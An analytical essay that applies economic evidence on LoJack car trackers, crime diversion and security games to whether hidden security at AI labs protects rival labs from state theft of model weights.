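The share of targets with protection determines how hard it is for a thief to find an unprotected one. If thieves stole as many cars as before but took only unprotected ones, the risk to each unprotected car would rise by about 11% when a tenth of cars had protection, double when half had it, and rise tenfold when nine in ten had it. At some point thieves could no longer steal as many, because unprotected cars would be scarce and their owners would start taking more care.

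Mayhew and colleagues made this calculation for London. In 1973 thieves took one in 32 of the cars without steering locks. By 1980, when about 81% of cars would have locks, thieves would have had to take one in 13 of the rest to steal the same number. The researchers thought that implausible and expected casual thieves to give up. Webb found no drop in the national theft rate after the agreement, but between 1980 and 1990 it rose by only about a fifth, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled. Part of that doubling came from victims reporting more of these thefts to the police and from the spread of car stereos, so it is weak evidence that car thieves had switched to stealing from inside vehicles.

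A security measure that reaches nearly everyone at once leaves thieves little time to adapt. In 2013 Apple introduced a lock that makes a stolen iPhone hard to use, and within three months almost 80% of iPhones had the software. Thefts from the person in England and Wales, which had risen by 7% in the year before, fell by 24% in the year after.

Diversion also depends on whether switching is worth the effort, which differs between thieves. Someone who takes a car for a ride home has little reason to drive to another state or learn to defeat an electronic lock. After Britain made motorcyclists wear helmets in 1973, thefts of two-wheelers in London fell by 24% in a year while thefts of other vehicles rose by 35%, presumably because a rider without a helmet was now conspicuous and few opportunists carried one. Professionals are more persistent. As steering locks spread through Britain, a growing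 proportion of stolen cars were never recovered, which Webb took as a sign that joyriders were dropping out while people who stole for money carried on. Some thieves thwarted by immobilisers began breaking into houses for the car keys or robbing drivers, which can do more harm per theft than the crime it replaces.

Which owners face more risk depends on how specific the thief's demand is. A gang that wants a getaway car can use almost anything, so protecting one model slightly raises the risk for owners of all the others. A parts dealer who wants a Windstar will look for another Windstar, so most owners are unaffected, but the risk can rise sharply for the few who own an unprotected Windstar. Thefts of the advertised Ford models rose by about half in states without LoJack, from a base of only 42 a year. The corresponding question for AI labs is whether a government that cannot get one company's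 AI model would settle for another's.

In most studies diversion is partial. Morgan and colleagues summarise a 1994 review by the criminologist René Hesseling for the Dutch justice ministry, which covered 55 studies of measures that made crimes harder to commit. In 33 of them some crime moved elsewhere, but never enough to cancel the benefit. In 16 no crime moved, and in the remaining six crime also fell among people or places the measure did not cover. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 such measures in 2009 and found diversion in 26% and benefits to others in 27%.

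These reviews probably miss some diversion. Most of the studies looked only at the surrounding area, so they could detect a burglar moving to the next street but not a workshop ordering its stolen minivans from another state. Few checked whether offenders had switched to a different kind of crime, and fewer than one in ten checked whether they had waited for a better moment.

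## Evidence on whether hidden protection deters thieves from every target

Thieves in Mexico knew which Ford models carried LoJack trackers, but thieves in the United States could not tell which cars had them. Shavell's model predicts that American thieves will therefore steal less from everyone, and that owners will buy too few trackers. Ayres and Levitt tested both predictions on American cities and found strong support.

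### How the tracker works

Gonzalez-Navarro describes a transmitter about the size of a deck of cards that fits in many places inside a car. It has its own power source, so it works even if a thief disconnects the car's battery. It sends nothing until the company switches it on, and police cars and helicopters can then pick up the signal through the walls of a warehouse or shipping container. The device cost $695 in 2005, according to a Nicholas Kristof newspaper column quoted on the blog of security specialist Bruce Schneier (2005, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures*).

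LoJack had a commercial reason to leave off the sticker. It sells the recovery of stolen cars, and a thief who knows that a car has a transmitter may search for it or get rid of the car sooner. The buyer therefore gets a better chance of recovering the car but no protection against the theft itself. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of Ayres and Levitt's working paper, reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars, and that the average loss per theft was about $1,000 with the tracker and $4,000 without it.

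This makes LoJack unusually good for measuring an externality. A deadbolt protects its owner and may also affect the neighbours, and the two effects are hard to separate. If a tracker cannot make its owner's car less likely to be stolen, any fall in thefts is a benefit the buyer has given to everyone.

### What Ayres and Levitt found

LoJack needs the cooperation of local police, so the company entered one market at a time. It started in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988, and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt could therefore compare cities that had LoJack with cities that did not yet have it, and account for changes that affected all of them. According to *Lojack*, a set of Notre Dame lecture slides on the study, the data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, and included each city's economy, police and age distribution.

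Theft rates also affect the use of LoJack, which makes its effect on theft hard to measure. *Property Is Theft*, a 1997 Slate column by the economist Steven Landsburg, notes that people buy more security equipment where theft is high and that regulators behave differently there. The cities that got LoJack had more theft, with about 18 stolen cars a year per 1,000 residents against 12 across all 57 cities. A simple comparison will make LoJack look useless or even harmful if owners buy trackers because thefts are rising, but too effective if the company tends to arrive when thefts are at their worst and would have fallen anyway. Landsburg reports that Ayres and Levitt found that LoJack had a very large effect after they dealt with this problem.

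They estimated that every three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. Thefts also fell in the rest of the state, though by less, and other crimes hardly changed. This is some evidence against diversion, because thieves moving to the suburbs or taking up burglary should have pushed those figures up.

Vásquez (2018), in *A Theory of Crime and Vigilance*, a preliminary draft, reports that Ayres and Levitt found a 17% fall in the theft rate four years after LoJack arrived, when no more than 2% of cars had it. This is consistent with the estimate of one theft fewer for every three trackers. A city of 1.4 million people, the average size of those that got LoJack, would have about 25,000 thefts a year at 18 per 1,000 residents. If it had one car for every two residents, 2% of its cars would be 14,000. That many trackers would prevent about 4,700 thefts, a fall of between 18% and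 19%.

In the same city, preventing a third of a theft a year at $4,000 per theft is worth about $1,300, nearly all of it to people other than the tracker's buyer. The buyer's car has a 3.6% chance of being stolen in a year, and the tracker reduces the loss from a theft by $3,000, so the buyer gains about $110 a year. That is less than a tenth of the total, as Ayres and Levitt reported. Landsburg estimates that a tracker costs about $100 a year and prevents about $1,500 in losses, in line with their conclusion that an additional tracker brought benefits up to 15 times its cost.

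The 15-to-1 ratio applies to high-crime areas and, as Ayres and Levitt put it, holds "at least historically". It would presumably shrink as trackers spread and left fewer thefts to prevent.

### Why a device in one car in fifty can matter

According to Morgan and colleagues, Ayres and Levitt suggested that a device in one car in fifty could cut car thefts by a sixth because many car thieves are prolific and may steal hundreds of cars a year. Someone who steals a single car would be right to ignore the device.

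If a share f of cars have trackers and a thief steals n of them at random, the chance that at least one has a tracker is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The Notre Dame slides give the example of a chop shop, a workshop that strips stolen cars for parts, when 3% of cars have trackers. If the shop handles 50 cars a year, the chance that none has a tracker is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, so the chance that at least one does is 78%. For 100 cars, the chance of at least one tracker is 95%.

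| Cars stolen or handled in a year | If 2% have trackers | If 3% have trackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 78% |
| 100 | 87% | 95% |

The 2% column is closer to what happened, because Ayres and Levitt estimated that typical coverage was still below 2% five years after the trackers entered a market. Even so, a professional thief who stole cars often would probably take one with a tracker within a year or two.

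The calculation assumes that every stolen car is equally likely to have a tracker, but owners installed LoJack almost only in new cars. The company estimated that about 15% of new cars in Massachusetts had it by 1997. A thief who specialised in new cars therefore ran a much higher risk than the table shows, while one who took ten-year-old cars ran almost none. Thieves can see roughly how old a car is, so LoJack was partly visible even in the United States and may have pushed some of them towards older cars. Such a shift alone would not lower total thefts, so it cannot explain the fall that Ayres and Levitt measured.

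Hidden trackers deter thieves only if stealing a tracked car has serious enough consequences. Losing one car out of 50 would reduce a thief's income by 2%, which is little reason to quit. But NBER reports that the arrest rate for stolen cars with LoJack was three times as high as for those without, and that the tracker led to the break-up of 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone. When police follow a signal to a chop shop, they also find other stolen cars and the people stripping them.

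Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 paper includes a model of this. Each car a shop takes in has a probability P of leading the police to it, and if they come, the shop loses everything. A shop that handles q cars therefore expects to earn

(ω(q) − B·q) × (1 − P)^q

where ω(q) is its income from q cars and B is what it pays the thief for each. The second factor is the chance that the police never find it. Every additional car puts at risk the profit from all the others, so the shop stops well before it runs out of cars worth buying.

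A simplified case with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the shop makes the same profit on every car. Its best volume is then about 1/P, so a shop with a 1% risk per car would handle about 100 cars. Now suppose that 2% of cars get trackers, and that police follow half of the tracked cars to the shop in time. The risk per car rises to 2%, and the best volume falls to about 50. The thieves who supplied the shop then have to find another buyer or steal less. A small number of trackers can have this large an effect because the penalty falls on the whole business.

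### What the non-buyers gain

Vásquez models the same benefit without repeated encounters. His thieves differ in how much they would give up by turning to crime, such as a job or their freedom. Each decides whether to attempt one theft and chooses a victim at random. Owners can take ordinary precautions or pay a fixed price for LoJack, which he assumes always defeats the thief. The owners who find other precautions most costly buy LoJack.

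When more car owners install LoJack, a hidden tracker, the average theft attempt becomes more likely to fail. Thieves who were only just willing to steal drop out, so everyone faces fewer attempts. Owners without LoJack benefit from this and can also spend less on other precautions. For a small change, each non-buyer's gain is roughly the fall in attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the loss if it does. Suppose attempts fall from 5 to 4 per 100 cars a year, nine in ten attempts succeed, and a theft costs the owner $4,000. Each non-buyer then saves an average of $36 a year. Few would notice that saving, but with 49 non-buyers for every buyer, it totals over $1,700 a year for each tracker.

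The model does not easily explain the size of the effect. If 2% of cars have a perfect tracker, the average thief's expected takings fall by only about 2%. For thefts to fall by 17%, thieves would have to steal more than 8% less for each 1% cut in takings. Such a strong response is easier to believe if professionals do most of the stealing and a tracker can put them in prison or out of business, so the argument depends heavily on the penalty and the repeated encounters. Alternatively, the 17% estimate may be too high.

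### Which thieves it deters

The argument applies best to a thief who knows some cars have trackers, steals often enough to expect to take one of those cars, and has something to lose if he does. Many car thieves are not like this. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (2026) cites a review by Clarke and Harris that distinguishes thieves who steal for joyriding, for transport and for profit. If 2% of cars have trackers, a teenager who steals two cars a year has a 4% chance of taking one with a tracker that year, and he may never have heard of LoJack.

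The condition with the least evidence is that thieves know how common the protection is. In a passage that Vásquez quotes, Ayres and Levitt assume that thieves base their decisions on the average installation rate. Thieves presumably learned about it from arrests, from each other and from publicity, but counts of stolen cars do not show what they believed.

The counts also don't show why thefts fell. Some of the fall probably came from the police jailing prolific thieves they caught through trackers and closing chop shops, which would reduce theft even if nobody else were deterred. Removing criminals benefits every car owner, as deterrence does, but it depends on catching people, and the benefit would disappear if trackers only recovered cars.

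Some thieves steal a car even when they know it has a tracker. A prosecutor who handled car theft cases, commenting on a blog post that Ayres wrote about the study, described a recent defendant who knew the car had LoJack and stole it anyway. The prosecutor still thought the device had some general deterrent effect, provided that nobody started putting stickers on the cars that had it.

### How well the estimate holds up

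The most often quoted figure, a 50% fall in car theft in Boston after LoJack arrived, is the weakest. NBER's summary mentions it alongside falls of 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. These are simple changes over time, so they include the effects of everything else that happened in those cities. By 2005, the column that Schneier quoted presented the Boston fall as LoJack's effect, claiming that it "reduced car theft there by 50 percent". The 17% and the one theft for every three trackers are better guides.

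Morgan and colleagues re-examined the American evidence in an appendix to their Home Office study, to test whether LoJack could have started the national fall in vehicle theft that began in 1991. They compared the year LoJack reached each state with the year thefts there peaked.

| State | LoJack introduced | Vehicle thefts peaked | Peak relative to LoJack's arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 1986 | 1975 | 11 years before |
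| Illinois | 1989 | 1979 | 10 years before |
| Michigan | 1989 | 1984 | 5 years before |
| New York | 1994 | 1990 | 4 years before |
| New Jersey | 1989 | 1990 | 1 year after |
| California | 1989 | 1992 | 3 years after |
| Florida | 1988 | 1994 | 6 years after |
| Georgia | 1990–94 | 1996 | 2 to 6 years after |
| Virginia | 1990–94 | 1991 | Unclear |
| Rhode Island | 1990–94 | 1990 | Unclear |
| States without LoJack | – | 1991 (average) | – |

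Thefts peaked before LoJack arrived in at least four of the ten states, and in 1991 on average in states without it, so LoJack clearly did not start the national decline. But the peak year is a crude test of whether LoJack reduced thefts at all. In Illinois, for example, thefts peaked a decade before LoJack arrived, and the table does not show whether they would have been higher in the 1990s without it.

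The city figures are more informative but mixed. In Boston, where LoJack spread fastest, vehicle thefts fell from 1986, the year it arrived, while violence kept rising until 1991. The two usually move together in the United States, so this is decent evidence that something specific to car theft had changed. Thefts in Chicago also began to fall at about the time LoJack arrived. But in Miami they kept rising for several years afterwards, and in New York they had already been falling sharply for three years before it arrived. Morgan and colleagues conclude that LoJack may have contributed to the turnaround in some areas, particularly Boston, but was certainly not the only cause.

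They also give some early numbers that cast some doubt on the one-in-three estimate. By the end of 1989 the company had installed 35,000 trackers in Massachusetts and south Florida and had recovered just over 900 cars. If every three trackers prevented one theft a year, 35,000 would prevent nearly 12,000, or about 13 for every car the company had ever recovered. This could happen if many of the recoveries put a prolific thief in prison or closed a chop shop, but it would be a large effect for 900 recoveries. The estimate is for central cities, and trackers elsewhere probably prevented fewer thefts, which makes the numbers somewhat easier to reconcile with it.

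Morgan and colleagues seem to have misread Ayres and Levitt's study on one point. They say it found that benefits spread to other kinds of crime, but its published abstract says that rates of other crime did not change appreciably. Morgan and colleagues' own conclusion, that LoJack affected only vehicle theft, therefore agrees with the study they were checking.

Ayres later wrote in the blog post that he thought LoJack also discourages many owners from faking thefts. He had spent a night with police in New Haven, Connecticut, who tracked a stolen car to the home of the owner's cousin. The owner, who had bought the car used and did not know it had LoJack, had arranged the theft to claim the insurance. If Ayres is right, cars with LoJack should be stolen less often than cars without it, contrary to what he and Levitt had assumed, and the difference would be a good estimate of how common faked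 thefts are. He described this as a study still to be done.

Fraud of this kind cannot explain much of the measured effect. A buyer who knows about the tracker can only be deterred from faking the theft of his own car. The measured effect is one fewer theft a year for every three trackers, so fraud could account for it only if a third of all buyers would otherwise have faked a theft every year. Fraud by owners of used cars is harder to rule out, because they may not know whether their car has a tracker, and that uncertainty could deter even those whose cars have none. The comparison Ayres proposed would also need care, since people who pay for a tracker may live where theft is common or be unusually honest.

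So LoJack probably reduced thefts from people who had not bought it, at least in some large cities. The size of the reduction is much less certain, and the estimate comes mainly from one study of a period when American crime rates were changing fast.

### Insurance discounts as a subsidy

Insurance gives owners even less reason to buy a tracker. According to NBER's summary, an uninsured owner in a high-crime area would gain from installing LoJack, but an insured one would gain much less because the insurer bears most of the cost of a theft. Field had made the same point about car security in general in *Crime Prevention and the Costs of Auto Theft*. He estimated that car theft cost the United States $6 billion in 1985, or about $45 per car. Because people paid most of this through premiums and taxes, individual owners had little reason to prevent theft, and he proposed that governments require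 built-in security in every car.

Insurers can partly correct this by charging less for cars with trackers. The discount acts as a subsidy, giving the buyer part of what the tracker saves other people. Ayres and Levitt judged that discounts at the time were well below the best level for society. Landsburg gives two reasons. An insurer with 10% of the market gets only 10% of the benefit when thefts fall across a city, so it has no reason to pay for the other 90%. Many states also made large discounts illegal.

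If the estimates are right, the first reason is less convincing for the worst-hit cities. With a general benefit of about $1,300 a year per tracker, an insurer with a tenth of the market would save $130, and perhaps another $110 on the tracked car. The tracker costs about $100 a year, so the insurer could have given it away at a profit. Legal limits may have stopped insurers from doing so, or they may have doubted that the effect was so large.

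Ayres later gave another reason for bigger discounts, that an owner who chooses a tracker shows he is not planning to fake a theft. Governments could also subsidise owners' precautions. In Vásquez's model, this raises precautions to the level owners would choose if they decided together. In the published version, Vásquez (2022) argues that a government may do better to subsidise precautions than to raise penalties.

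Landsburg suggested subsidizing hidden devices and taxing visible ones such as burglar alarms. Insurers do not necessarily distinguish between the two. Electric Insurance's *Save money on your car insurance and stop a thief* lists discounts of up to 15% for any of several devices, including both alarms and recovery systems, depending on the state and the type of device. An insurer that gives a discount for an alarm may be encouraging its customers to shift theft to other cars, some of which it may also insure.

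## How the argument changes for a state attacking a few AI labs

LoJack worked against thieves who stole dozens of cars a year and risked arrest each time. A government that wants a frontier model has a handful of labs to choose from and needs to succeed at only one. Hidden protection still makes the lab that has it safer, but it helps rival labs only if it makes the government attack less, which is harder to achieve than with car thieves.

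### Where Shavell's assumptions fail

In Shavell's model, any small drop in takings makes every thief rob slightly fewer houses, because the last house he robs is barely worth the effort. A spy agency considering an attack on a lab is probably far from that break-even point. If it expects to gain far more than it spends, a modest fall in its chance of success makes the attack less profitable but doesn't stop it. The agency gives up the attack only if its expected net gain falls below zero.

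Shavell's households are also too numerous for any one of them to affect how much thieves steal. With three labs, each is a third of the attacker's options, so his belief about one lab strongly affects his overall estimate. A lab that deterred an attack would also keep more of the benefit. If the attacker picks among three equal labs at random, each lab gets a third of any reduction in attacks, whereas *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* put the LoJack buyer's share below a tenth.

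In Shavell's example, a safe is worth buying because it reduces how much a burglar takes. A state attacking an AI lab either copies a usable set of weights or doesn't, so security works mainly by lowering the state's chance of success. A second frontier model is worth much less to the state than the first, so one success can make up for several failures.

The attacker also has little to fear from the police, and the victim may not be sure who attacked. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) model deterrence in cyberspace with a defender who can only imperfectly attribute attacks.

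Finally, a burglary mostly hurts the household, but a stolen model could hurt people who have never dealt with the lab. A lab deciding how much to spend on security has no commercial reason to count most of that harm.

### Three labs and one attempt

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, have equally good models. Stealing any one model is worth $100 million to the attacker, and an attempt on any lab costs $10 million and succeeds half the time. The attacker makes one attempt and has no reason to prefer one lab, so it chooses at random. The figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

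The attacker has a 50% chance of stealing a model worth $100 million, so he expects to make $40 million after the cost of the attack. Each lab's share of the 50% risk is 16.7 percentage points. Now lab A strengthens its security so that an attack on it succeeds only 10% of the time.

| | Theft from some lab | Theft from A | Theft from B | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lab hardens | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | $40m |
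| A hardens visibly | 50% | 0% | 25% | $40m |
| A hardens secretly | 36.7% | 3.3% | 16.7% | $26.7m |

If the attacker can see what A has done, he attacks B or C instead. The total risk stays at 50%, but A's risk from this attacker falls to zero, while B's and C's each rise from 16.7% to 25%.

If A hardens secretly and the attacker knows only that one of the three labs has done so, he still chooses at random. One time in three he picks A, where he will probably fail. The total risk falls to 36.7%, and B's risk stays at 16.7%. The attacker makes as many attempts as before, so the whole improvement comes from attacks on A that now fail.

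The drivers without LoJack in Ayres and Levitt's cities did better than lab B because thieves there stole fewer cars. For B to gain in the same way, the attacker would have to give up. He still expects to make $26.7 million, so he will give up only if failing at the hardened lab costs him enough to wipe that out. He picks A and fails 30% of the time (a third of 90%). The penalty L would have to satisfy

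0.3 × L > $26.7 million

which means L must be more than about $89 million. That is almost nine times what the attempt costs him and nearly as much as the model is worth. A hacking tool that the attack exposed could conceivably be that valuable to an intelligence service, but an ordinary failed intrusion surely isn't.

If one of n labs has secretly hardened its security, the attacker gives up when the penalty exceeds about $44 million × (n − 1). That threshold is $89 million for three labs, $400 million for ten, and $4.4 billion for a hundred. Having fewer labs therefore helps deterrence, because the attacker is more likely to hit the hardened one.

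The share of labs that harden matters even more. If two of the three harden secretly, the total risk falls to 23.3% and a penalty of about $22 million would deter the attack. If all three harden, the attacker expects to break even without any penalty, and it no longer matters whether he can see the protection. But if two labs harden visibly, he always attacks the third, whose risk triples to 50%.

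The public's interest differs from both A's and B's. Suppose a theft costs the lab $20 million and everybody else $500 million. Visible hardening is worth $3.3 million to A but nothing to the public, because a theft from some lab is as likely as before. Secret hardening is worth $2.7 million to A and $67 million to the public. A therefore does slightly better by letting attackers see its defences, even though the public would be much better off if they were hidden. A's interest would be closer to the public's if A would also suffer when a foreign government obtained B's model, for instance by facing a new competitor.

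### Attackers who try again

A state that fails at one lab can move on to the next. Suppose it can make one attempt on each lab and stops as soon as it has a model. Without hardening, its chance of getting one rises from 50% with one attempt to 87.5% with three, since it fails only if all three attempts fail.

He might instead attack all three labs at once. This costs him more, because he pays for every attempt, but it makes sense if a failure at one lab would warn the others, for example if he is using the same software flaw against all of them.

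| Attacker's method | What is measured | No lab hardens | A hardens visibly | A hardens secretly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Theft from some lab | 50% | 50% | 36.7% |
| | Theft from B | 16.7% | 25% | 16.7% |
| One lab after another | Theft from some lab | 87.5% | 75% | 77.5% |
| | Theft from B | 29.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% |
| All labs at once | Theft from some lab | 87.5% | 75% | 77.5% |
| | Theft from B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

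When the attacker goes from lab to lab, secret hardening at A makes B less safe, and by nearly as much as visible hardening does. An attacker who would have got A's model and stopped now fails there and carries on to B. Hidden protection diverts him too, only later and after he has wasted some money. Secrecy no longer lowers the total risk more than visibility does. (In the visible case an attempt on A would only break even, and the table assumes that the attacker skips it.)

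When a state attacks all the labs at once, visible hardening at A doesn't divert attacks to B, because B was already a target. B's risk is 50% whatever A does. Visible hardening is slightly better for the public than hidden hardening, because it deters the state from attacking A.

Retries also raise the penalty needed for deterrence. Suppose only a hardened lab can impose the penalty. An attacker who suffers it at A then knows that B and C are soft, which helps him when he retries. The penalty needed to deter his first attack therefore rises from $89 million to about $149 million.

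A simultaneous attacker is easier to influence. It decides how many labs to attack, and each additional lab adds less to its chance of success, so a moderate penalty can make it attack fewer. If A has hardened secretly, a penalty above roughly $19 million makes the attacker target two randomly chosen labs instead of three, which lowers B's risk from 50% to 33.3%. Above $50 million, it attacks only one, and B's risk falls to 16.7%. In this case, hidden protection helps a rival even when the penalty is well below the level that would stop the attack altogether.

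These calculations all assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker gets one per lab. If the attacker could keep trying the same lab with a fresh 50% chance each time, he would eventually succeed whatever A did. Real attempts fall between these two cases, because a lab that notices an intrusion will usually close the hole, while an attacker who fails unnoticed learns what to avoid. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) model a repeated contest in which the attacker learns from the defender's signals and from the result of each attack. They find that secrecy and deception can still make security less expensive for the defender, possibly for more than one period, so the advantage of hiding can last beyond the first attempt.

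### Fifty cars and three labs

When 3% of cars have trackers, a chop shop that handles 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of taking in at least one of them. Someone who makes three attempts at the same rate has a chance of less than 9%:

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%

For three attempts together to carry the same 78% risk, each would need about a 40% chance of running into a trap. Hidden protection against a state therefore has to be common at the labs, or very likely to catch an intruder, to work the way LoJack did. With only three labs, coverage cannot be as low as 3%, because a trap at just one of them gives a single random attempt a one in three chance of meeting it.

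An intelligence service also attacks many other organisations, and it could meet hidden defences there as often as a car thief meets hidden trackers. That would matter for labs only if being caught elsewhere also set back its attacks on labs, for instance if a tool exposed at a bank became useless against a lab.

### Models with a strategic attacker and few defenders

The example assumes the labs' security is fixed, but labs choose it partly in response to one another. Shavell mentions an early model of this by P'ng (1990), in which two households choose visible precautions. If thieves observe those precautions perfectly, the households can end up in an endless race. P'ng avoids this by letting each household choose its level of precaution at random, with known odds, as a poker player does when deciding whether to bluff.

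*Contagion and Observability In Security Domains* (Bachrach, Draief and Goyal, 2016) uses the same device for computer security. Two defenders each have something worth 1 to lose. Each chooses and pays for a security level s, and a direct attack on a defender succeeds with probability 1/(1 + s). The attacker sees both levels and makes one attack. If it succeeds, it reaches the other defender with probability q, and its success there depends on that defender's own security.

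The attacker always hits the defender with less security. If the two levels are equal, either defender can divert the attack to the other by spending slightly more. If they are unequal, at least one defender would rather change its spending. No fixed pair of levels is stable, so each defender picks a level at random from a range. If each unit of security costs 1 and attacks don't spread, the defenders choose levels between 0 and 1 and spend an average of two-thirds each.

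A defender gains nothing from this competition on average, because he spends everything he might have saved on staying ahead of the other. The attack succeeds two-thirds of the time in this case, so the pair loses 0.67 to the attacker and spends 1.33 on security, which adds up to all they had. The paper gives a cooperating pair's total spending as about 0.6, but this contradicts its own theorem, which correctly implies that the pair should spend nothing. Raising both defenders to security level s costs 2s and saves less than s, because the attacker hits only one of them.

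More defenders make the race worse by raising average spending. Under the paper's formula, three defenders spend about 0.79 each, compared with 0.67 each for two. The third defender raises total spending by about one unit but lowers the attack's chance of success by only two or three percentage points, to 64%. Contagion reduces spending, because a defender gains less from diverting the attacker to another target if the damage may spread back. This might apply to some extent to labs that share contractors or software.

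Bachrach and colleagues conclude that a government should tax security when attackers can see it and subsidise it when attacks land at random and can spread. The tax would be a mistake for AI labs if the public bears most of the loss, because spending that is wasteful for the labs can still be too low for everybody else. With two defenders who spend nothing, the attack always succeeds. In the race they spend 1.33, which lowers the chance of success to 67%. If the public loses more than three times what the victim loses from a theft, the race leaves society better off than no security would.

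Security levels for labs come in steps, and the paper has an example in which two defenders each choose level 0, 1 or 2 and a successful attack always spreads. When each step costs between about 0.15 and 0.21, the pair would do best at level 1, but both choose level 2. When each step costs between 0.5 and 0.63, level 1 is still best for the pair, but both may stay at level 0. Two labs facing the same attacker could therefore buy too much security when it is cheap and too little when it is expensive. Cerdeiro, Dziubinski and Goyal, in *Contagion Risk and Network Design*, also find that spending on protection against an intelligent adversary can be too high or too low depending on its cost.

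In the Bachrach model the attacker can pick the weakest target without penalty. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) adds a penalty for precise targeting. The attacker sees every defender's security and chooses a probability of attacking each one, but his payoff falls the further he moves from treating them all alike. The paper justifies this penalty on the grounds that such targeting would require very precise knowledge of each defender's investments.

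If targeting takes the attacker little effort, a defender who spends more on security can expect a large drop in his own chance of being the target. The others respond by spending more too, which leads to what the paper calls an "arms race" with too much spending. The excess can be small. In one example with two connected defenders, each chooses a 66% chance of immunity when 63% would be best for the pair. If targeting takes enough effort, the attacker chooses almost at random, and everybody spends too little because each ignores the protection he gives his neighbours against contagion.

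A state attacking a few labs can study each one closely, and the cost of doing so is probably small compared with the value of a frontier model, which suggests an arms race in security among the labs. But if the labs' important defences are hidden, the state is closer to an attacker choosing at random. Acemoglu and colleagues also mention an attacker who chooses targets by their characteristics but not by their security. Spending more on security doesn't discourage this attacker, so it doesn't divert attacks to other labs. A government that goes after whichever lab has the best model would behave like this.

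In the two models with results on observability, the attacker always attacks somebody, so protection cannot deter him. Neither model therefore tests deterrence, the main way hidden protection might help rivals. Both models do show that a few defenders who realize they can divert attacks to others may spend a lot to do so.

### When the softer target holds less dangerous goods

The three labs in the example had equally good models, so a diverted theft was as bad as the original. Real labs' models differ in quality. *Network Security under Heterogeneous Cyber-Risk Profiles and Contagion* (Botteghi, Centonze and colleagues, 2026) presents a security game in which attackers and defenders may value the same target differently.

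Suppose A's model is worth $100 million to the attacker, the models at B and C are worth $60 million each, and the harm to the public from a theft is proportional to the model's value. Suppose also that an attack succeeds half the time. If no lab hardens its security, the attacker targets A, and the expected harm is 50 on a scale where the theft of A's model counts as 100. If A visibly hardens its security, the attacker turns to B or C. The risk of theft rises from zero to 25% at each of them, but the expected harm to the public falls from 50 to 30.

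Hidden protection does better still if the attacker goes for the hardened lab. If he thinks each lab is equally likely to be the hardened one, he still attacks A, fails nine times out of ten, and the expected harm falls to 10. But he may guess that the lab with the best model has the best security. If he puts the chance that A is hardened above about 62%, he attacks B or C instead, and the expected harm is 30 again.

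*"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* gives the general version of this argument. In its example, a hundred residents suffer ten burglaries a year. A burglary costs ninety of them $10,000 and the other ten $30,000, for example because they would lose things of sentimental value. An alarm costs $1,500, and burglars avoid any house that has one. Only the ten with the most to lose buy one. There are still ten burglaries, but the total loss falls from $120,000 to $100,000, for $15,000 spent on alarms. According to the article, Ayres and Levitt acknowledged leaving out a similar benefit, which arose when LoJack shifted some thefts to older cars.

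This depends on the people with the most to lose buying the most protection. Householders do so because they bear the loss themselves. A lab bears only part of the harm from a stolen model, so a lab with an unusually dangerous model doesn't necessarily have an unusually strong reason to protect it. The article also lists limited wealth and poor information among the things that can upset the pattern. A small company with a dangerous model may be unable to afford the security that a richer rival with a safer model can buy.

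The article's thieves also gain nothing from the extra harm they do, so a burglar doesn't mind switching to a victim who will be less distressed. But the abilities that make an AI model dangerous, such as finding security flaws, are often what a government wants it for. A less dangerous model is therefore usually less valuable to the government, which may not accept it as a substitute.

An attacker is less selective when attacks are cheap. In the example, he will still attack B after A improves its security unless B's model is worth less than $20 million to him, a fifth of what A's is worth. A lab whose model is clearly behind the leader's can therefore still become the target, although the public loses less if the attacker succeeds there. Diverting the attacker is harmful when the less secure lab's model is about as capable as the leader's, and worse if that lab has trained something more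 dangerous than outsiders realise.

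## Which security measures at an AI lab stay hidden from an attacker

The labs in the example hardened their security either visibly or secretly, but a real lab uses dozens of measures, and an attacker may know about only some of them. The lab publishes some itself, and outsiders can work out others from job advertisements, suppliers, conference talks or probing. An intruder discovers the rest only by running into them.

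The table sorts the main measures by how an attacker learns of them. Most come from RAND's lists for SL2 to SL4. The last two columns are judgements, because nobody has measured how long a lab's defences stay secret or how they affect other labs.

| Measure | How an attacker learns of it | How long it stays hidden | Likely effect on rival labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval for access to weights | The lab publishes it | Not at all | Diversion |
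| Limit on outbound traffic | The lab publishes it | The exact limit, perhaps months | Diversion |
| Guards, security products, size of the security team | Job advertisements, suppliers, talks | Weeks or months | Some diversion |
| Speed of software updates | Probing from outside | Days | Some diversion |
| Monitoring of staff | Staff know it exists but not what sets off an alarm | The details, perhaps years | Small |
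| Decoy machines, files and passwords | Contact | Each one until an intruder touches it | Helpful if the intruder loses something that he needs elsewhere |
| Marks in the weights | After the theft, if ever | Possibly for good | Very small |

### Measures that a lab publishes

Under two-person approval, nobody can reach the model weights without a second employee's consent, so a spy who has bribed one employee or stolen one account still needs a second. RAND lists this measure for security level 3 (SL3), and Anthropic announced in 2025 that it used both two-person approval and limits on outbound traffic.

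Suppose 20 people have access to the weights, and each has a 2% chance of working for a spy in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 33%, but the chance that at least two do is only 6%. With ten people, the figures are 18% and under 2%. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of a two-person rule, since a spy who has recruited one employee may find it easier to recruit that employee's friend. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to reduce access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure without a drastic cut, for instance to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

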